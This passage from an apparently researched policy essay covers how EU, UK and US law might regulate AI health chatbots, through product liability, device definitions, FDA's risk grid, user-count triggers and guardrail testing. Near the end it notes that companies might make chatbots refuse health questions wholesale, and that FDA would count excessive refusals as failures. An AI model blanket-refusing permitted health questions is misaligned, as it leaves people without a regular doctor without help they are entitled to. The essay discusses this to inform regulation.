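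A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court considers how the maker presented the product, but also its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. Under the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. A court could therefore give some weight to the words "not intended for diagnosis" and still find a health chatbot defective.

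The Directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A person who lost money by following a chatbot's investment tip, or lost a job because of a wrong score, would have to rely on other laws.

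A health chatbot's maker would probably argue that its answers are information, which the preamble says is not a product. The EU Court of Justice drew the same line under the old directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the tip had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot seems different from a newspaper because the software composes the answer itself, so a model that reliably misjudges severe asthma is malfunctioning. No court appears to have decided the point under the new Directive.

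In May 2025 a federal court in Florida considered a similar argument in a lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old. It let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeal court reviewed that distinction.

Foreseeability works fairly well in liability law because the court only has to decide whether the maker should have expected the use that led to one injury, not list everything people might do with the product. But the court decides after the injury has happened. Someone falsely reassured by a chatbot must also prove that earlier treatment would have helped, which is often hard even when the court presumes the product was defective.

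### General product safety and Annex XVI

Two other European laws apply before anyone is hurt. The General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, covers products intended for consumers and products that consumers are likely to use even if they weren't the intended users. A product must be safe under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". Its maker must analyse the risks, keep technical documentation and report serious accidents, and authorities can order a recall. The safety assessment includes a product's learning and predictive functions where relevant.

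This regulation fills gaps left by more specific product laws, so it could reach a fitness band that falls outside the medical device rules. An authority could ask whether users foreseeably rely on the band's blood pressure estimates and whether a falsely low reading puts them at risk. The regulation less clearly covers software sold on its own, because its text refers to "items" and does not mention standalone apps. The AI Act's preamble describes the regulation as a safety net for AI systems that are related to products and are not high-risk. That description supports covering a talking toy but does not settle whether a chatbot on a website is covered.

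The other law is Annex XVI of the Medical Device Regulation, which comes closer to a function-based rule than anything else in European device law. It lists six groups of products that must meet device requirements although they have no medical purpose:

- contact lenses and other items placed in or on the eye;
- products that a surgeon puts into the body to change its shape or fix body parts in place;
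- injectable fillers for the skin;
- equipment for removing or destroying fat;
- equipment that emits strong light or other radiation onto the body, such as lasers for removing hair or tattoos;
- equipment that stimulates the brain with currents or fields that pass through the skull.

The last group already matters to some AI companies, since a headset that stimulates the brain to improve concentration is covered even if its maker sells it to gamers. If software adjusts the stimulation, the maker has to address the software's risks too. The maker of a listed product has to show that it performs as claimed, but not that it benefits a patient.

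The European Commission can add groups to the list if a non-medical product resembles a medical device already on the market in its characteristics and risks. This power is not limited to hardware. The Commission could, for example, add software that estimates blood pressure, and a maker could not then avoid regulation by calling the estimate a wellness insight. A group for conversational software would be much harder to define, because the wording would have to cover a chatbot that guides people through depression without also covering one that chats about a bad day at work.

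The procedure is slow. EU lawmakers adopted Annex XVI in 2017, but it could not apply until the Commission had written common specifications for the listed products, which took effect in June 2023. An AI product category can appear and disappear in less than six years.

### Britain reconsiders its definition

Britain may change its definition of a medical device. In September 2025 the government announced an independent commission, led by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, to advise the MHRA. The commission heard from more than 12,000 people, and its report, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), came out on 10 September.

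HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants an updated definition to make clearer when AI products count as devices. The commission was concerned that many AI makers declare their own products Class I, so people outside the company know little about the risks and benefits. It thought some of these products might need more oversight than self-registration. It also proposed fines for manufacturers that break the law, and staged routes to market, in which hospitals use a product under extra controls while its maker gathers evidence for full authorisation.

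These recommendations depend on one another. If Britain widened the definition but left Class I alone, a wellbeing chatbot might only move from no review to self-certification. Fines for breaking device law would not apply to a product outside the definition. But widening the definition while keeping today's demanding route to approval as the only one could drive more products out of the country, as happened with Ash. A staged route would let a company like Slingshot sell its chatbot under supervision before finishing all its trials.

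On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). In practice it has accepted that the definition needs work. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the MHRA will consult in 2027 on how to decide whether an AI product is a device and which class it belongs in, which was the commission's first recommendation. A timetable for all the recommendations is due by spring 2027.

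That consultation will probably decide whether intended purpose remains the main test in Britain, and how the rules treat general-purpose chatbots and wellness products. There is support for some kind of change. HTN notes that 73% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework ensures safety and performance. But people who answer such calls tend to have a complaint, and those who consider the rules insufficient may not agree on a new test.

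### The FDA's risk grid

In the United States, the main document is FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 with 26 questions for the public. It would assess a product function on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists its four levels:

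1. non-directive, meaning it gives information without pointing to an action;
2. action-directing;
3. action-taking under a health professional's supervision;
4. fully autonomous.

The second scale rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the two scales to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk standard that device makers already use.

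Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes examples from the FDA paper that show how the scales interact. Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though both outputs are only text. Among software that acts by itself, software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks as less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

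The grid depends mostly on what software does and very little on what its maker calls it. In FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. The agency would also judge a conversation by how it is likely to develop, because a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction. Functions for patients may rank higher than the same functions for doctors, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. FDA would count too much caution as an error as well as too little, so a chatbot could not score well by sending everybody to hospital.

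However, the grid applies only to products that are already devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA did not say which generative AI functions are devices, although this is the threshold question for many developers. The chest pain advice is high risk if it comes from a product sold for triage, but the grid may never apply if the same advice comes from a general-purpose chatbot with a disclaimer.

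FDA could not use the grid alone to decide what counts as a device, because the statutory test is intent. It could treat parts of the grid as design evidence of a medical purpose, for instance if a function regularly tells individual patients what to do about a serious illness. Going further would probably require an act of Congress. FDA expressly left open whether its ideas fit within its existing powers, and Lenz thinks its ideas for monitoring products after sale may not fit.

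#### Files on the underlying models

Many medical products run on a model that another company built. The discussion paper suggests that model developers could voluntarily give FDA a confidential file, which a device maker could cite in its own application with the developer's permission. The file might describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, how it fails in health care, how well it performs for different groups of people, and whether the developer promises to announce updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

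This would mainly help small device makers, which can't easily test a model they don't control. The developer would gain less. Innolitics reports that FDA acknowledged a "limited incentive to disclose", and suggests that a good file might attract customers who need clearance. A company that also sells a consumer chatbot has another reason to hesitate, because a list of the model's failures in health care is written evidence that the company expects people to use it there. FDA could remove that worry by promising not to treat a file as evidence of intended use.

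#### More monitoring, less testing before sale

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a product before sale if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and checking whether performance drifts. Innolitics calls this the most important idea in the paper because the cost of studies before sale can bankrupt a company. Innolitics helps companies get clearance and would gain business from such a system.

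The change could also reduce the incentive to avoid device status. Woebot Health said it closed its app because of the cost and difficulty of authorisation, and a cheaper route might have changed that decision. Lenz is sceptical because FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make it. The trade would work badly for rare but fatal errors, which monitoring detects only after they have happened.

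### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies responded.

Provider groups asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The request is partly self-interested, because it would shift responsibility away from doctors. But the argument is good, because doctors would struggle to test these devices, just as employers struggle to test a chatbot for hiring under the EU AI Act. The request covers only devices, however, so a doctor who uses a chatbot that its maker says is purely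 educational would still bear the responsibility alone.

The most detailed industry comment came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, hospitals and developers of the underlying models. It supported the two scales but wanted FDA to decide first whether each software function is a device, applying the exclusions Congress wrote in 2016. It argued that neither the use of generative AI nor a clinical setting should settle that question. It also objected to treating functions for patients as riskier by default, since a tool that collects points to raise at the next appointment differs greatly from one that recommends changing a dose today.

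The Chamber agreed that a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer does not make an output less directive. This is a notable concession from a business lobby, but it applies only to products on the grid. The Chamber also warned that if a small difference in wording moves a product into a much stricter category, companies will design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. This is roughly what happens now at the boundary between wellness products and devices.

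Patients' priorities were clearer in an earlier FDA consultation on how to monitor AI devices after sale. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules (Healthcare Dive). Stronger reporting would help patients only if it covered the products they use, and device reporting does not cover bad advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

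### Proposals from researchers

Some academic proposals would enforce the current test more firmly rather than change it. In a 2023 article in Nature Medicine, *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices*, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues argued that chatbots used in patient care already count as devices and were too unreliable to be approved. Their argument is persuasive for a chatbot sold to clinics for diagnosis. It is less persuasive for a product whose maker claims no medical purpose, because European authorities would have trouble classifying it as a device, however unreliable it was.

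Weissman and colleagues showed that written instructions failed to keep two language models within FDA's limits, and concluded that such models need regulation if clinics formally deploy them. A regulator could adapt their method to test a product by sending it a standard set of medical requests, counting how many answers would need authorisation under FDA's criteria, and comparing the result with the maker's description. The test would be inexpensive, but its result would depend on the requests. Almost any capable model will name a diagnosis if the tester asks persistently enough, so a fair test would also need conversations like those users have.

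The legal scholars Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt go further in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025). Makers of medical devices usually state a purpose first and then look for the risks of that purpose. For language models, the scholars propose starting with the wide range of things a model can do and the harm that could follow, then narrowing to a use the maker can justify. This would stop a maker from ignoring a risk by leaving it out of the label. It would also be a lot of work for a model with thousands of uses, and someone would still have to decide which makers must do it.

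Other proposals would regulate medical AI more like a doctor than a device. Innolitics notes that FDA's paper cites a licensing framework by Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel (2026). Licensing laws usually apply based on what a person does, so someone who diagnoses and treats patients cannot avoid them by calling himself a wellness guide. A licence for AI systems could work like this too, but it would raise the same question as the Illinois therapy law about which conversations count as practice.

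### Five possible triggers

These laws and proposals rely on five kinds of fact to decide whether a rule applies.

| Trigger | Where the law already uses it | How a maker can avoid it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | EU definition of a medical device | Change the wording | Misses products that people use medically anyway |
| Design | FDA's rule on intended use | Remove revealing features | Misses a plain text box |
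| Actual use | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Avoid finding out | Blames a maker for customers who break its rules |
| Foreseeable use | EU product liability and safety law | Restrict the product so that the use becomes unlikely | Catches almost every general tool |
| Capability | California's law on companion chatbots | Remove the ability | Catches products that nobody uses that way |

Regulating a product based on the company's claims about it is the easiest approach to apply, because a regulator can quickly check the company's website and the company knows before launch whether the rules apply. It also encourages honest labelling. But when a product is useful without any claim, as a capable chatbot is, whether it is regulated depends mostly on how careful the company's lawyers are.

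Design is harder to disguise, but if a crisis protocol or a warning about chest pain counts against the maker, some makers will leave it out. A regulator that relies on design would need to exempt features whose only function is to protect users.

#### Is every use of a general model foreseeable?

The usual objection to regulating by foreseeable use is that people will ask a general-purpose chatbot about everything, so its maker would have to comply with every law at once. This is right if foreseeability triggers a full review before sale, because no company could run a clinical trial, a lending audit and a hiring assessment for the same chatbot. A smaller duty would not require all of these. The law can also make the trigger workable by naming the uses that matter, as the AI Act does in its high-risk list, and by requiring a level of use or harm that is more than occasional. The EU's new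 bans on AI-generated intimate images take another approach, applying when the harm is foreseeable and reproducible and adequate safeguards are lacking.

#### Free speech

Regulating software by its capability or foreseeable use raises a constitutional problem in the United States if it leads to licensing. A law that requires a government permit for software that answers questions about treatment restricts what people can read, and the Supreme Court held in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that speech does not lose its protection just because a professional says it. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. At an early stage of the Character.AI case, the Florida judge declined to hold that they are.

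Rules triggered by a company's claims can also raise free-speech problems. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned a drug company salesman's conviction because the government had prosecuted him for truthful statements about off-label use. Duties to test a product, report serious incidents and disclose error rates are probably easier to defend than a ban on answers, although the Constitution also limits compelled disclosure.

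#### Access and small makers

If a capability trigger brought heavy duties, the simplest response for companies would be to make their chatbots refuse health questions, which would most hurt people without a regular doctor. FDA's scoring ideas partly address this by counting excessive refusals and unnecessary hospital trips as failures, along with missed emergencies. Under that scoring, a company couldn't meet a duty to answer safely by having its chatbot refuse.

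Small makers have a different objection, which is the cost of testing. A company with five employees can reword a product's stated use for free but cannot afford a large testing programme, and a rule based on capability would apply to it as soon as it connected an app to a powerful model. Shared tests and documentation for the underlying models would lower the cost. A threshold based on the number of users would too, but it could exempt a dangerous product that has few users.

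### A small share of a very large number

Actual use can be hard to measure because a regulator could count either the share of a product's use that is medical or the number of people who use it for medical purposes. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot has 400 million users a week, each of whom sends 25 messages. Health messages make up 3% of the total, but they come from 60 million people, who send five each. Suppose a small symptom app has 200,000 users a week, who also send five messages each, all about health. The chatbot gives a harmful answer to one health message in 10,000, and the app to one in 1,000.

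| | General-purpose chatbot | Symptom app |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a week | 10 billion | 1 million |
| Health messages | 300 million (3%) | 1 million (100%) |
| People asking about health | 60 million | 200,000 |
| Covered if most messages concern health? | No | Yes |
| Covered if over 1 million people ask about health? | Yes | No |
| Harmful answers a week | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk to each person asking | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |

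A predominant-use test misses the chatbot by a wide margin, and the near-exclusive test from the American cigarette case would miss it by more. The head-count test catches it. The chatbot causes thirty times as many harmful answers as the app, even though each person who uses it is ten times safer. (The last row assumes that nobody receives two harmful answers.)

Which test is better depends on its purpose. Courts used the share of use to infer a seller's intent because it is some evidence of what a product is for. The number of people is a better guide to total harm, which a public health authority would want to reduce. Neither test measures the risk per person, which someone choosing between the two products needs to know.

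The share is also easy to manipulate. If the chatbot's maker adds a popular coding tool and total messages double, the health share falls to 1.5% even though the same 60 million people still ask about their health. A count of those people would not change, and it is less sensitive to how broadly the regulator defines health. If only one in ten of them wants to know what illness they have, the count is still 6 million, well over the threshold.

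A head count is more sensitive to measurement error than a share of messages. Companies would have to sort messages automatically, and even a good classifier makes mistakes. If it wrongly labels 1% of non-medical messages as medical, the measured share rises from 3% to about 4%. But a user who sends 25 messages and never mentions health has a 22% chance of at least one wrong label (1 − 0.99²⁵), if the errors are independent. That would add about 75 million people to the count, more than the 60 million who really asked about health. If the regulator counted only people with three or more labelled messages, the number wrongly counted would fall below 1 million. A rule of this kind therefore has to specify the method of counting as well as the threshold.

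User numbers already trigger duties in other areas of law. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including foreseeable negative effects on public health, regardless of the service's stated purpose. A chatbot that searches the web might qualify as a search engine. These duties are far lighter than medical device approval, so they suit a trigger based on size.

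For health products, combining the two tests would make more sense than using either alone. Regulators could continue to use claims and design to decide which products need device authorisation, so the symptom app would need it. They could use the number of users to bring very large general-purpose products under a shorter list of duties, such as testing how they handle emergencies and reporting serious harm. The user threshold would create a boundary of the kind the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned about, but companies are unlikely to turn away millions of users to stay below it.

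### Remedies short of device status

Requiring companies to test their guardrails would hold them to their own disclaimers. A company that says its chatbot is not for diagnosis could have to show how often the chatbot diagnoses people anyway. FDA's discussion paper includes a suitable test for devices. It checks whether a product stays within its stated scope when users try to trick it, manipulate it emotionally or gradually change the subject. There is no technical reason to limit that test to devices.

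Guardrails can also be built into a product's structure. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product, which FDA cleared in December 2025, as a language model that talks to the patient while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. Innolitics counts it as a cleared device built on a language model, although other counts published in August 2026 still listed no authorised device that used generative AI. The design works for a narrow task such as following up with patients between visits. A general-purpose chatbot has no single protocol to follow, so its maker could use this design only for a few dangerous subjects, such as insulin doses.

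Duties triggered by known use would begin when a company learns that many people use its product for a regulated purpose. The Council of the EU's 2022 text on general-purpose AI would have partly worked this way, by requiring providers to act on misuse they detected. Such duties could lead companies to stop checking how people use their products. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by giving credit to a company that enforces its own bans, as the court did for Thomson Reuters. They could also hold companies responsible for what they had good reason to know, and require the largest ones to analyse a sample of conversations. OpenAI already publishes estimates of how many people ask ChatGPT about health, so it could hardly claim not to know about that use. Sampling does reduce users' privacy, and it should not require employees to read identifiable medical conversations.

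The least burdensome remedy is the public "Disqualification Statement" that delegates at the MHRA's workshop suggested. Consumer protection authorities might be able to enforce it where the MHRA could not. If a company wrote that its chatbot never interprets test results and the chatbot did so every day, the statement would be misleading. The US Federal Trade Commission and its British counterpart can act on misleading statements whether or not the product is a medical device. A statement that only repeats the disclaimer would add little. It would be much more useful if it had to include the results of the guardrail tests and an estimate of how many people use the product for the disclaimed purpose.
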